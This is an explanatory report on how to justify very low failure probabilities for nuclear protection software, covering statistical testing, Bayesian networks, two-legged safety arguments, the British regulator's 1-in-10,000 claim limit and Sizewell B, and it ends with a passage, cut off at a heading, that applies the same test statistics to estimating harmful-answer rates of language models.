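Running ten times as many tests lowers the bound by a factor of ten, while raising the expert's belief that there are no faults from 10% to 90% lowers it by a factor of 28 with no extra tests. Under the uniform prior, an expected pfd of 1 in 117,000 takes 117,000 tests, or more than two years at ten minutes each. An expert who is 90% sure that there are no faults can reach the same figure with about a month of testing.

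The tests do little to check the belief that the software is fault-free, even though that belief greatly reduces the number of tests needed. Software with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of passing 4,600 tests, so passing them all is only weak evidence that the software is fault-free. The belief must also come from evidence other than the tests. If an expert becomes 90% sure after hearing that the software passed, using that figure in the formula counts the same tests twice. The claim also depends on there being no genuine failures, because even one reduces the belief to zero.

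### What could justify the belief

Bishop and colleagues suggest that an expert might argue from simplicity. If a system has a very simple function and a simple design, and its developers have used formal verification (a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification), there is some chance that it has no faults. Bishop and colleagues think real experts would find this easier to defend than the claim that a program is too complex to be free of faults but still has a tiny pfd.

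The argument is plausible for a small interlock but much weaker for Sizewell B's primary system. A proof also does not cover errors in the specification, so the belief cannot be stronger than the expert's confidence that the specification is right.

A track record could support a figure for θ directly. If a team has written eight similar programs and all eight were free of faults, a uniform prior on θ gives a 90% chance that the ninth is too. But it is hard to establish that the first eight were fault-free. Years of service without a failure would not show it for programs that meet only one demand a year. Exhaustive testing would, but if a program is small enough to test exhaustively, it can be shown to be fault-free without relying on a track record.

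The NRC's network produces a less encouraging result. For the Idaho control system, the median number of remaining faults is three and the 5th percentile is zero, so the probability of no faults is between 5% and 50%. With that probability, the bound after 4,600 tests would be no lower than 1 in 16,500. The published project data that the researchers used are similarly discouraging. In the best category, developers introduce 4.8 faults per function point and remove 98% of them, which leaves about five faults in a typical protection program. Many of these would have no effect on a shutdown, so the data understate the chance that the software is free of dangerous faults, but the data are still hard to reconcile with a belief of 90%.

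### How well experts' estimates match outcomes

Nobody can check an expert's estimate of a protection program's pfd against the true value, because nobody ever learns it. Bishop and colleagues think judgements about how development quality affects reliability often understate the uncertainty. Researchers at Brookhaven admit the lack of data made it difficult to validate their experts' figures.

The experts also disagreed with each other. Their estimates of the chance that checkers find faults left over from earlier phases fell into a high group and a low group. Two of the seven thought that installation neither adds nor removes faults, but in the finished network it adds about ten faults to the Idaho system.

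The network's estimates can be roughly compared with fault records for the two trial systems. According to the network, developers introduced about 121 faults into the Idaho system and 6 remain, so the checkers should have found about 115, but the records that the researchers used contain nine. For the Korean prototype, the checkers should have found about 124 before installation, but the records contain 33. These gaps remain even though the researchers had already used the records to revise the experts' figures.

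Developers probably corrected many faults without writing a report, which would explain part of the difference. The comparison also depends on which faults are counted. Factory tests of the whole Idaho control system found 71 software anomalies, of which seven concerned the safety system. The network is meant to count only faults that could prevent a shutdown.

The gap affects how confident one can be that the software has no faults. The network implies that checkers found 95% of the Idaho system's faults. If that is right and they found only the nine recorded faults, the expected number remaining is about half a fault, and the software is more likely than not to be fault-free. If the network's own count is right, the software probably still contains at least one fault.

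The 10,000 statistical tests provide another check, although they covered only one type of accident. A system with the network's average pfd for the Idaho system, 6 in 10,000, would pass all of them about once in 420 attempts. A system at the median, 9 in a million, would pass 91% of the time. The tests are therefore consistent with most of the network's distribution, but they greatly reduce the small chance of a very bad system, which had produced the high average.

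### Software failure probabilities in current risk models

The NRC does not need reliability figures to license a digital system, because it relies on engineering criteria and expert judgement. In 2013 it noted a lack of consensus on how to quantify the reliability of digital systems. Brookhaven had compared the available methods against ten criteria, including whether anyone had validated the method and whether the necessary data existed, and had then chosen to try Bayesian networks alongside statistical testing. The NRC said it would consider guidance on using the results if the models proved practical and useful.

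Idaho National Laboratory (2024) describes BAHAMAS, a method for new software with little or no operating history. It combines a Bayesian network with human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make mistakes in a task, and with a model of failures that disable several components at once. Human reliability analysis is a natural choice because most software faults begin as somebody's mistake, and analysts already use it in PSA for plant operators' errors. Experts may also find it easier to estimate how often a reviewer overlooks an error than to estimate faults per function point.

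According to Idaho National Laboratory's *BAHAMAS Calculation*, the network treats software failure as an unobservable variable and infers it from observable ones. It uses intermediate variables to keep the tables small. If twelve inputs with three levels each feed one variable directly, its table has 531,441 columns. If they feed it through four intermediate variables in groups of three, all the tables together have 189 columns. The intermediate variables add further assumptions, because a particular combination of inputs from different groups can no longer have an effect of its own.

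In Europe, Bäckström, Holmberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of reactor protection system software reliability*, proposed a method for PSA that combines indirect and direct evidence. Indirect evidence generally concerns how the software was built and checked, and direct evidence how it has performed. The method gives a failure probability to each application software module, whereas the NRC's network covers only the failure of the whole system to shut the reactor down. This lets a PSA represent a fault that disables one shutdown function and leaves the others intact, but it requires more numbers from the same small body of data.

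The American and European estimates share some of that data, so agreement between their pfds would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates. Of the 4,460 demands behind the NRC's figures, 3,360 concern a single digital platform, according to later work by Bäckström. Those 3,360 demands alone support a pfd of only about 1 in 730 at 99% confidence, so any lower figure for a system on that platform depends on other evidence or on judgement.

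## Does combining independent lines of evidence justify a stronger claim?

An operator who cannot support a low enough pfd with one kind of evidence can add another kind. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, expects the safety case for a computer-based safety system to have two legs, production excellence and independent confidence building.

### What each leg contains

Production excellence concerns the supplier's work. ONR looks for design practice that follows current standards for safety software, a modern quality management system, and a test programme that covers every function. Before installation, people who did not specify or design the system check each phase of development against the one before, then check the complete system against its specification. After installation, people who did not specify, design or make the system devise a demonstration that it works with the plant.

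Independent confidence building normally begins after the supplier has finished, because ONR wants the checks to apply to the delivered product. A team independent of the supplier searches the final software for faults, checks how the supplier designed and built it, assesses the supplier's tests, and judges whether the specification was adequate. Repeating the supplier's checks with the same tools would probably miss the same faults, so ONR wants different methods wherever reasonably practicable. Statistical testing can belong to either leg. If the supplier has already done it, the independent team assesses those tests instead of repeating them.

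Work an operator does to make up for a gap in the supplier's process cannot also count as an independent check. For example, an operator who uses static analysis (examining the code without running it) to make up for poor code reviews would need a different tool for the independent static analysis.

If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, ONR requires the operator to repair them, re-examine the whole production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. This is sensible because the number of faults found is evidence about the number missed. If the team's methods detect four faults in five and the team finds 20, about five probably remain after the repairs. ONR also warns that an analysis tool may report only one example of each type of error, and that an unreported example could matter more for safety.

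Strong evidence in one leg can reduce what ONR requires in the other, but both have to be sound. If an independent check removes 80% of the faults, a program that started with ten still has two, and one that started with 100 still has 20. Good production records are not enough on their own either, because careful teams also make mistakes, and the records do not show whether they made one in this program.

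### The static analysis at Sizewell B

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, cite Sizewell B's primary protection system as an example of a two-legged case. One leg used indirect evidence, such as the quality of the design process. The other used direct evaluation of the finished system, including static analysis.

Ward calls the analysis "retrospective", meaning that the analysts worked on code that Westinghouse had already written. They used MALPAS, a set of analysis programs from TA Consultancy Services. MALPAS translates source code into its own language and looks for sections that can never run, loops with no exit, and variables that the program reads before giving them a value. It also works out which outputs follow from which inputs along each path through a routine, and analysts can compare the result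 with a mathematical specification. Suppose a routine should shut the reactor down above 330 °C, but a programmer has entered the limit in Fahrenheit. MALPAS would show a shutdown signal for readings above 626, and an analyst with the specification would see the mistake without running a test.

However, the station runs machine code, which a compiler produces from the source code and which is stored in memory chips. In 1992 Pavey and Winsborrow of Nuclear Electric described how to demonstrate that the contents of the chips were equivalent to the source code. ONR now expects a similar step for class 1 systems, which is to translate the machine code back into a form that can be compared with the specification.

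How much the analysis adds to the case depends on what the analysts found. Finding only unused variables would not weaken the evidence about Westinghouse's process, but under ONR's present guidance, several errors in the shutdown logic would oblige the operator to re-examine that whole process. Even if the analysts found no errors, the specification could still be wrong, and tests that relied on the same specification would not rule this out.

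### How much a second leg adds

Suppose an assessor thinks that each leg has a 5% chance of being unsound, and that the claim is true if at least one leg is sound. If the legs are independent, the chance that both are unsound is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

Suppose that part of each 5% is the chance of a flawed specification, which would make both legs unsound. The shared part counts in full toward the combined doubt, and only the remaining parts can be multiplied together. The table shows the result, and its last column applies the worst-case formula for expert judgement, x + y − xy, to a claim that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000.

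| Shared part of the 5% | Doubt with both legs | Worst-case pfd |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 1 in 385 |
| 1 percentage point | 1.2% | 1 in 85 |
| 2 percentage points | 2.1% | 1 in 48 |
| 4 percentage points | 4.0% | 1 in 25 |
| All 5 | 5% | 1 in 20 |

If only a fifth of the doubt is shared, the combined doubt is already more than four times the figure for independent legs.

Multiplying the doubts also gives the wrong answer if both figures include the assessor's starting belief. Suppose the assessor was 80% sure of the claim beforehand (odds of 4 to 1), and either leg alone would raise this to 95% (19 to 1). Each leg then multiplies the odds by 4.75, and both together raise them to 4 × 4.75², or about 90 to 1. This leaves a doubt of 1.1%, even though the legs are independent. Multiplying the two 5% doubts gives 0.25%, which is too low because it counts the initial 80% twice. For an assessor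 who started at 50%, the doubt would be 0.28%, close to the product, if each leg alone still raised confidence to 95%.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2003), in *Multi-Legged Arguments*, began to develop a theory of such combinations, and their 2004 paper is a later version. They divide the doubt in a leg into two parts. One is a, the chance that the claim is false even though the leg's assumptions hold. The other is p, the chance that the assumptions are false, in which case they pessimistically treat the claim as false too. Then:

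doubt = a × (1 − p) + p

If 4,603 failure-free tests represent real demands, they leave a doubt, a, of 1% about a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands. If the assessor is 99% sure that the tests do represent real demands, the doubt about that assumption, p, is also 1%, and the total doubt roughly doubles to 2%. Running more tests reduces a, but the total doubt cannot fall below p.

Bloomfield and Littlewood then consider two statistical legs, each with a and p equal to 10%. One leg gives 81% confidence. With two, the result depends on the chance that both sets of assumptions are false:

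- if this is 1%, confidence rises to 89.1%;
- if it is 5%, confidence rises to 85.5%;
- if it is 10%, so that the assumptions always fail together, confidence stays at 81%.

Confidence cannot exceed 90% in these examples because the calculation adds no confidence when both legs are valid. If the claim were certain whenever both were valid, which Bloomfield and Littlewood consider perhaps unrealistically optimistic, two legs with independent assumptions would give 97.2%.

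Combining legs of different kinds can justify greater confidence. Suppose one leg is a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, with a 10% chance that the specification is wrong, and the other is the statistical leg with 81% confidence. If the doubts about the two legs are independent, the combined doubt is 10% of 19%, or 1.9%. But Bloomfield and Littlewood think the doubts are unlikely to be independent. If testers discovered that their tests did not represent real demands, they might also wonder whether the engineers had understood the plant well enough to write a correct specification. A single test failure caused by a fault that the proof supposedly excluded would also refute the proof, leaving the assessor with only the test record.

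Designers could deliberately choose legs with different weaknesses. Bloomfield and Littlewood think this might be easier for arguments than for systems, but that each leg would then have to rely on fewer assumptions and would need more evidence. The effort involved matters, since assurance of a 20,000-line safety system on the Paris RER railway took 100 person-years. Bloomfield and Littlewood also mention a study of physicists' measurements of constants such as the speed of light, which found that physicists overstated the accuracy of their results for more than a century, even though many groups were checking one another's work.

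### When good news lowers confidence

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a testing leg and a verification leg with a Bayesian network small enough to solve by algebra. The network relates the system's pfd to the correctness of the specification and of the test oracle. The model assumes that a wrong oracle never reports a failure, and that any program passes verification against a wrong specification.

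In one example, an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. The software then passes 4,602 tests and the verification. If the oracle is certain to be right even when the specification is wrong, the doubt that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 is 0.022%. If the oracle is certain to be wrong whenever the specification is, the doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times higher. The evidence and the assessor's opinion of the specification are the same in both cases. In a less extreme example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12% and both together leave 4.5%, compared with the 1.4% that multiplying the two doubts would give.

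Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which favorable evidence lowers confidence in a claim. In one, an expert is 99.6% sure that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 and expects it to be around 1 in 2,500. The system then passes all 17,921 tests, when the expert would have expected about seven failures. Either the program is better than the expert thought, or the oracle is missing failures. The expert's probability that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%. Because this expert believes that a wrong oracle usually comes with a wrong specification and a worse program, confidence in the claim falls to 67%.

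The next case has two legs, each of which is good news by itself.

| Evidence | Confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 failure-free tests | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

An assessor who already has the test results would become less confident on learning that the verification had succeeded. The assessor thinks the program has only about a 1% chance of being free of faults even if the specification is correct, and so expects the verification to fail. Success is more than 100 times as likely if the specification is wrong, because any program would then pass. The assessor's probability that the specification is wrong therefore rises from 0.03% to nearly 4%. The assessor also believes that a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, so the 10,006 tests lose much of their value.

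A second protection channel that can shut the reactor down by itself never makes a shutdown less likely when one is needed, but a second line of evidence may lower confidence in a claim. In the cases Littlewood and Wright tried, adding tests to a successful verification never lowered confidence, but in one case 19,921 failure-free tests raised it by less than 0.01 percentage points.

Littlewood and Wright say that real experts seem unlikely to hold some of the beliefs in the two-legged case, such as near-certainty that the specification is right, and they take no position on whether the effect occurs in practice. The result also depends on the assumption that any program passes verification against a wrong specification. If a wrong specification were as hard to satisfy as a correct one, a successful verification would be no reason to suspect the specification. Littlewood and Wright think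 the effect could survive some relaxation of this assumption.

The silent oracle seems more realistic, because a badly connected test harness can easily miss failures. Testers can guard against it by giving the oracle some responses they know are wrong. If it rejects them, the lack of failures is much better evidence about the program.

Assessors still have no standard way to do these calculations. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) propose a method that uses the way an argument breaks a claim into smaller ones. They describe it as simple and sound.

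### The track record of a development method

Much of the case for production excellence depends on the belief that a good method produces good programs. The most direct evidence for this is the method's record. Suppose n projects have used the method and all of them succeeded, meaning that each program met its reliability target. Suppose also that each project is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success. For an observer with no other knowledge, the calculation is then the same as for failure-free tests under a uniform prior:

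chance that the next project succeeds = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that the next system built by the same method will succeed is 86% after five successes and no failures, and 95% after 20. Reaching 99% takes 98 successes in a row, and few organisations can have built that many protection systems by one method.

Littlewood and Strigini consider even this calculation optimistic, because the new project may differ from the old ones in ways that matter. They point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure, for example, how similar building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire control system. An observer who started with a more favourable opinion of the method would learn little from one more success. Protection systems also face so few demands that it is hard to know whether past projects succeeded.

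A track record and a test can support each other, but Littlewood and Strigini do not expect a dramatic improvement. Suppose eight past successes make an assessor 90% sure that a new program has a pfd of 1 in 10,000. If the alternative is a pfd of 1 in 100, passing 1,000 tests practically rules it out, but if the alternative is 1 in 5,000, passing them raises the assessor's confidence only to 91%.

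### Credit for following a standard

A supplier may argue that a program written with IEC 61508's techniques for SIL 3 has a pfd in the SIL 3 band. Under the track-record formula, an observer could be 95% sure that the next compliant program has a pfd below 1 in 1,000 only if 18 earlier ones were all known to have met that figure. Showing this at 99% confidence would take 4,603 failure-free tests of each earlier program, or about 83,000 in all, compared with 4,603 for testing the new program directly.

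The record of 18 programs would also be useful for later projects, so an industry might find it worth the cost of collecting. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini found little quantitative evidence of this kind for most development methods. Five years later, Littlewood and colleagues concluded that complying with the standards of the time was not enough to confirm that a system was fit for its purpose.

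ONR gives limited credit for complying with the standards. They are not mandatory, but ONR says that following them greatly assists the case for production excellence, provided that the operator justifies each departure. For a class 2 system built with SIL 2 techniques, ONR's starting point is a pfd of 1 in 100, the least demanding end of the SIL 2 band. Stronger evidence in both legs can lower this to 1 in 1,000 at best. For class 3 the starting point is 1 in 10 and the limit is 1 in 100. Additional evidence can therefore improve the claim by at most a factor of ten in these classes. An operator cannot multiply two legs that each support a pfd of 1 in 100 to claim 1 in 10,000, because both legs concern the same software.

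Two lines of evidence can also share a source of doubt if both rely on the same standard. ONR refers operators to IEC 61508 both for development techniques and for choosing the independent checks. If the standard overrates a technique used in both legs of the argument, both are weaker than they look. Statistical tests of the finished system are less exposed to this problem, because a failure-free run is equally strong evidence whichever techniques the developers used.

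## Why does the British regulator limit claims to one in ten thousand?

If a protection system passed 460,515 statistical tests without a failure, which is possible in principle, its operator could be 99% confident that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) was below 1 in 100,000. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) would still credit the system with a pfd no better than 1 in 10,000. This figure is a claim limit, the lowest failure probability that a regulator will credit to one system, whatever the evidence.

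### The current limits

ONR sets its limits in its guide to computer-based safety systems. The latest edition appears to be the one reissued in December 2023. Without a robust justification, an operator can claim no better than about 3 in 10. ONR chose that figure so that a claim of about 1 in 10 would clearly need a justification. If the operator provides one, the limits depend on the system's safety class.

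| System | Initial credit | Best credit |
|---|---|---|
| No robust justification | 3 in 10 | 3 in 10 |
| Class 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Class 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Class 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Several low-grade systems taken together | – | 1 in 10 |

For control systems, which run continuously, the same numbers apply to dangerous failures per year. ONR also treats chips that engineers configure with a hardware description language as software, because designing them is about as complex as designing software.

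In class 1, which covers reactor protection, the initial credit and the best credit are the same.

The last row concerns control systems and similar equipment that can stop a fault before it places a demand on the protection system. Suppose a fault occurs once a year and the tolerable accident frequency is once in 10 million years. The protection system then needs a pfd of 1 in 10 million. If the operator claims that three control systems would each stop nine faults in ten, the fault reaches the protection system once in 1,000 years, and a pfd of 1 in 10,000 is enough.

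ONR warns inspectors about such claims because the three systems may share a software fault, and because a reviewer may not notice credit that is already included in the assumed fault frequency. The lower frequency can also make the protection system seem less important to safety than it is. ONR therefore allows a factor of ten for all the control systems together, so the protection system needs a pfd of 1 in a million. If the operator claims more, inspectors consider whether to assess each control system as a safety system.

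### Where the figure came from

The limit was already in place in 2008. In that year's edition of the guide, ONR called its approach "conservative and cautious" and said that it agreed with public statements in five documents. These were:

- a 1992 report by the Health and Safety Executive on the tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations;
- the 1998 report of the study group on computers in safety-critical applications;
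- a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency;
- the standard IEC 61226;
- the common position of European regulators on safety-critical software.

The current edition cites later versions of the three international documents, keeps the 1998 report and drops the one from 1992.

The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations set up the study group, which Littlewood chaired. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that only "quite modest" reliability could be demonstrated. In 2008 ONR also referred inspectors to two papers, from 1991 and 1992, as precedents on the regulator's view of the Sizewell B software.

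Both editions justify the limit on the grounds that techniques are immature and may be impractical to apply to real systems, and that computer-based systems can be complex, configurable, novel and hard to maintain. None of these reasons leads to a particular number.

The 2008 edition contained another route to 1 in 10,000. It credited each safety integrity level (SIL) with the least demanding end of its band, so SIL 1 supported a claim of 1 in 10, SIL 2 supported 1 in 100, and so on. SIL 4 is the highest level in IEC 61508, so the best possible credit was 1 in 10,000.

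The limit is also close to what testing can show for a reactor protection system, since supporting a claim ten times lower would take nearly nine years of tests. If that were the reason for the limit, it would depend on the price of computing, but the figure did not change between 2008 and 2023.

There is good evidence that nobody can demonstrate extremely low failure rates for complex software before it enters service. The choice of 1 in 10,000, instead of 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 100,000, is a judgement. The documents that ONR cites support the limit less strongly than independent documents would, because ONR helped to write the common position, which itself relies on IEC 61226.

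ONR has never called the limit permanent. In 2008 it said that advances in software engineering might allow a "strong case" for a lower figure, and that it would not rule such a case out. The current edition of its guidance asks for an "adequate case", which ONR would have to assess. Both refer to better techniques, so an operator could not count on an exception just by running more tests.

### How Sizewell B reached one in ten million

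Sizewell B's protection needed an overall pfd of 1 in 10 million. ONR gives the typical split as 1 in 1,000 from the computer-based primary system and 1 in 10,000 from the secondary:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

The simpler system therefore had the stricter requirement. ONR says the justification relied on the secondary system being simple and hardware-based. Engineers can examine a simple circuit much more thoroughly than 100,000 lines of code, and a hard-wired system cannot contain the primary system's software faults.

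The multiplication still assumes that the two systems fail independently. The primary misses 1 in 1,000 demands, and the secondary must fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 of those missed demands. If it failed on 1 in 100 of them, perhaps because the designers of both systems had misunderstood the same plant fault, the overall pfd would be 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times worse than required.

The secondary system does not cover the rarest faults, so the overall figure does not apply to them.

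ONR now expects other stations to follow the same pattern. If the most important safety functions need diverse systems and one of them is computer-based, at least one other should not be. In 2008 ONR described a simple hardware-based secondary system as the ideal, but the current guide says such a system should be provided.

### Why two computer systems' figures cannot simply be multiplied

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software points out that multiplying the pfds of two computer-based systems gives their combined pfd only in the special case of statistical independence. Two independent systems at the limit would have a combined pfd of 1 in 100 million. In general, the combined pfd can be anywhere from zero, if the two never fail on the same demand, to the pfd of the better system, if it fails only when the other does. For two systems at the limit, that upper bound is 1 in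 10,000.

Separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult demands. The Task Force adds that the two systems may share parts, such as an operating system or a model of smart sensor.

The Task Force requires designers to use functional diversity wherever possible, which means that each system detects the same fault in a different way. One might shut the reactor down when the temperature rises too far and the other when the pressure does. If one program mishandles temperature readings, the other can still shut the reactor down because it does not use them. However, nobody can precisely measure how much this reduces joint failures.

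ONR calls the question open "despite significant research". One of the papers it cites, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, considers an inspector who has some degree of belief that two systems are no worse than independent. A simple calculation shows why that belief matters so much. Suppose the inspector is 90% sure that two systems with pfds of 1 in 10,000 are at least as good as independent, and assumes the worst otherwise:

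0.9 × 1/100,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/100,000

The second system then improves the claim by a factor of ten instead of 10,000. If the inspector is 99% sure, the factor is about 100. In both cases, the result depends almost entirely on the remaining doubt.

ONR may still accept two computer-based systems as a special case. The operator has to examine all the relevant scientific and technical issues, review precedents, obtain a third-party assessment where warranted, and keep up with new developments. Each system must also meet ONR's full requirements on its own. The Task Force similarly forbids an operator to substitute four systems, each with a pfd of 1 in 10, for one system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000, even though the four figures multiply to the same number.

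### A pair in which one channel may have no faults

In 2011 Littlewood and John Rushby described a case in which multiplication is justified. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains their result for a system with two channels, either of which can bring the plant to a safe state. Channel A performs the full function and is too complex for anyone to believe it has no faults, so the assessor estimates its pfd, pA. Channel B does only what safety requires and is simple enough that it may have no faults, so the assessor instead estimates pB, the probability that it contains at least one.

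The system can fail on a demand only if A fails and B contains a fault. The next demand affects whether A fails, but it cannot affect whether B contains a fault, because that was settled when the developers finished the code. Therefore:

probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ pA × pB

Two pfds cannot be multiplied in this way because a difficult demand can make both channels more likely to fail. The product of pA and pB is an upper bound because it assumes that B, if faulty, fails whenever A does. If pA and pB are both 1 in 1,000, the bound is 1 in a million.

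In practice, nobody knows pA or pB, and the assessor's doubts about them may be linked. If the engineers misunderstood what the plant needs, A probably fails more often and B is more likely to be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared causes into one probability, C, and assume that both channels always fail if a shared cause exists:

pfd = C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates for the two channels when there is no shared cause. The table shows the result when both are 1 in 1,000.

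| Probability of a shared cause (C) | pfd of the pair |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,900 |

The chapter sets C at 1 in 100,000, which it describes as the British nuclear industry's claim limit for common-cause faults per operating hour. This gives a pfd of 1.1 in 100,000. ONR's limit for a computer-based system is a different measure, 1 in 10,000 per demand. With ONR's figure as C, the pair is ten times more reliable than channel A alone but no more reliable than one system at the limit.

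The main objection to using the result for very low claims is that once C is larger than the product of the other two terms, it determines the answer, and tests of the two channels do little to measure C. To reach Sizewell B's 1 in 10 million, an assessor would have to be more than 99.99999% sure that the channels share no serious mistake.

The estimate for B is also demanding, because a PB of 1 in 1,000 means being 99.9% sure that the program has no faults. Under the rule of succession, reaching that confidence from a track record alone would take 998 similar programs, all known to be fault-free. The chapter suggests that formal verification could support it, but notes that the proof could mislead if the proof tools are unsound or the formal specification is inconsistent, wrong in places or incomplete.

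Even an assessor who is only 90% sure that B has no faults gets a pfd of about 1 in 9,100 for the pair when C is 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for A alone. This supports ONR's preference for a simple second system, since simplicity is the most plausible reason to believe that a system has no faults. The same reasoning applies whether B is hard-wired or a very small program, so an operator might use it to argue for a special case.

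### Software in probabilistic safety analysis

The limit applies only to high-confidence claims, so ONR may accept a lower best estimate for software in a PSA if the operator justifies it.

Using the high-confidence figure in a PSA can change which equipment looks most important. Suppose a shutdown fails if either the software or the control rods fail, and the best estimate for the rods is 1 in 20,000. If the analyst enters 1 in 10,000 for the software, the software appears to cause two-thirds of the failures. If the analyst instead enters the best estimate from the same test record, 1 in 66,000, the software's share falls to 23%. An operator relying on the first calculation might spend money on the software when the rods matter more.

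Analysts often use high-confidence figures for software when most of the other data are best estimates, which "can skew results", according to a study for ONR by ATLAS, a consortium of the German reactor safety organisation GRS and the consultancy Corporate Risk Associates. The consortium reviewed 52 documents, surveyed specialists and held two workshops in 2022. It also found little guidance on how to produce a best estimate for software, and concluded that no single method was sufficient.

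The participants described different practices. EDF Energy occasionally used better figures than its component assessments supported, with additional justification, and did not model software in the same way at every station. AWE, the nuclear weapons manufacturer, generally left software failure out of its quantitative risk assessments. At another site, designers had historically avoided software, so it had little effect on the calculated risk.

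Aviation analysts do not include software in their final risk figures. They sometimes add round failure probabilities, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, in a separate study to see how reliable the software would need to be. NASA does include software failures. It identifies the functions a mission depends on, models how they could fail, and combines past experience with test results to estimate the probabilities. The consortium thought this method complex and probably time-consuming, and doubted that it would suit the nuclear industry.

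On the second day of the industry workshop, participants discussed leaving software out of the PSA, including it only in an initial sensitivity study, modelling only the links it creates between systems, and trying new methods such as Bayesian networks. Leaving software out makes the other equipment easier to compare, but it assumes the software never fails. A sensitivity study, which repeats the PSA with different software figures, shows whether the uncertainty in those figures matters. The Task Force requires operators to assess how sensitive the plant's risk is to the reliability targets.

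The links between systems can matter more than the exact pfd. Suppose one control system performs three functions, any one of which would prevent an accident, and each fails once in 100 demands. An analyst who treats the functions as independent gets a combined probability of failure of 1 in a million. If they always fail together, the probability is 1 in 100. ONR expects the analyst to model the loss of all the functions as a single event unless the operator can justify treating them as independent.

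Software can also cause accidents by acting when it should not, for example by closing a valve during normal operation. ONR treats such spurious actions as possible starting points for an accident, and analysts usually estimate their frequency at 50% confidence.

### Other regulators

The Task Force requires operators to treat claims below 1 in 10,000 for a single software-based system with "extreme caution", but it does not set a fixed limit. This requirement applies only where somebody has set a numerical reliability target. The Task Force also recommends that designers consider a simple second system that is not computer-based, whereas ONR expects them to provide one.

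Finland's requirement of 1 in 100,000 for reactor shutdown, as quoted in 1997, is ten times stricter than the best figure ONR accepts for one computer-based system. However, it applies to the shutdown function, which a designer could share between two systems. A claim that one computer-based system met it alone would now call for extreme caution under the common position of the Task Force, which includes Finland's regulator, STUK.

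The American regulator, the NRC, needs a numerical limit less than ONR does, because it licenses digital systems using engineering criteria and expert judgement instead of reliability figures.

### The case against a fixed limit

The limit is partly arbitrary because nothing about software changes at 1 in 10,000. Littlewood, whose study group ONR cites, later joined Strigini in rejecting a single limit for all systems.

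A defender of the limit can reply that more tests do not reduce some doubts, such as whether the specification or the list of demands is correct. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a mistake of this kind makes the system fail on every demand, the expected pfd cannot be lower than 1 in 10,000. Few assessors could honestly claim to be more than 99.99% sure that there is no such mistake. This argument overstates the risk, because most mistakes would affect only some demands, but it is still a better reason to stop near 1 in 10,000 than the length of the tests.

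The limit also gives operators little reason to gather better evidence in class 1. After 46,050 failure-free tests, another 414,465 would take almost eight years and leave the licensing claim unchanged. The extra tests could support a lower figure in the PSA, but an operator is unlikely to pay for them for that reason alone.

Here the limit probably encourages a better use of money. If the two systems failed independently, adding a simple hard-wired system with a pfd of only 1 in 10 would reduce the combined pfd by the same factor of ten. The hard-wired system might also act on demands that the testers never thought of, which eight more years of testing from the same list would not include.

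The objection that the limit is too blunt is harder to answer. If testers can try every input to a program, the only doubts left concern the specification, the oracle and the hardware, and these doubts may be small for a very simple function. The program would still get no more credit than a much larger one that met the same criteria.

ONR lists complexity among the factors behind the limit. A designer with a simple function can avoid the limit by using a hard-wired system, but this is becoming less practical as conventional sensors and actuators become unavailable. A hard-wired replacement that uses a programmable chip counts as computer-based.

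## Can the same statistics show that an AI system rarely fails?

The formula for failure-free tests applies to anything that responds to demands drawn at random from a fixed mix. A large language model, an AI system that writes text in reply to requests, meets far more demands than any protection system. Suppose each request counts as a demand and each harmful answer as a failure. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in a million is harmful, a developer needs about 3 million representative trials without a harmful answer. For 99% confidence, the developer needs 4.6 million.

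Developers need claims this low because they have so many users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September 2026, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If one in a million of them gets a harmful answer each week, that is 1,200 people. A protection system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher, would fail about once in 10,000 years if it faced one demand a year.

### Where AI is easier to test

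Running 3 million ten-minute reactor simulations one at a time would take 57 years. A language model answers in seconds, and many copies can run at once. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests from each of five models, more than 15 million in all.

AI systems in use also produce large samples. A hundred stations running for 60 years would place about 6,000 demands on their protection systems. A popular AI service that handles a billion requests a day receives 6,000 in about half a second. A developer can therefore predict a failure rate before release and compare it with the actual rate a few weeks later, whereas nobody ever learns the true pfd of a protection system.

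Service data show failures only after they have reached users, which is tolerable for clumsy advice but not for help with making a weapon. Tests before release still have to meet the conditions that apply to protection software: a known operational profile, independent trials, unchanged software and a reliable oracle.

### The mix of requests

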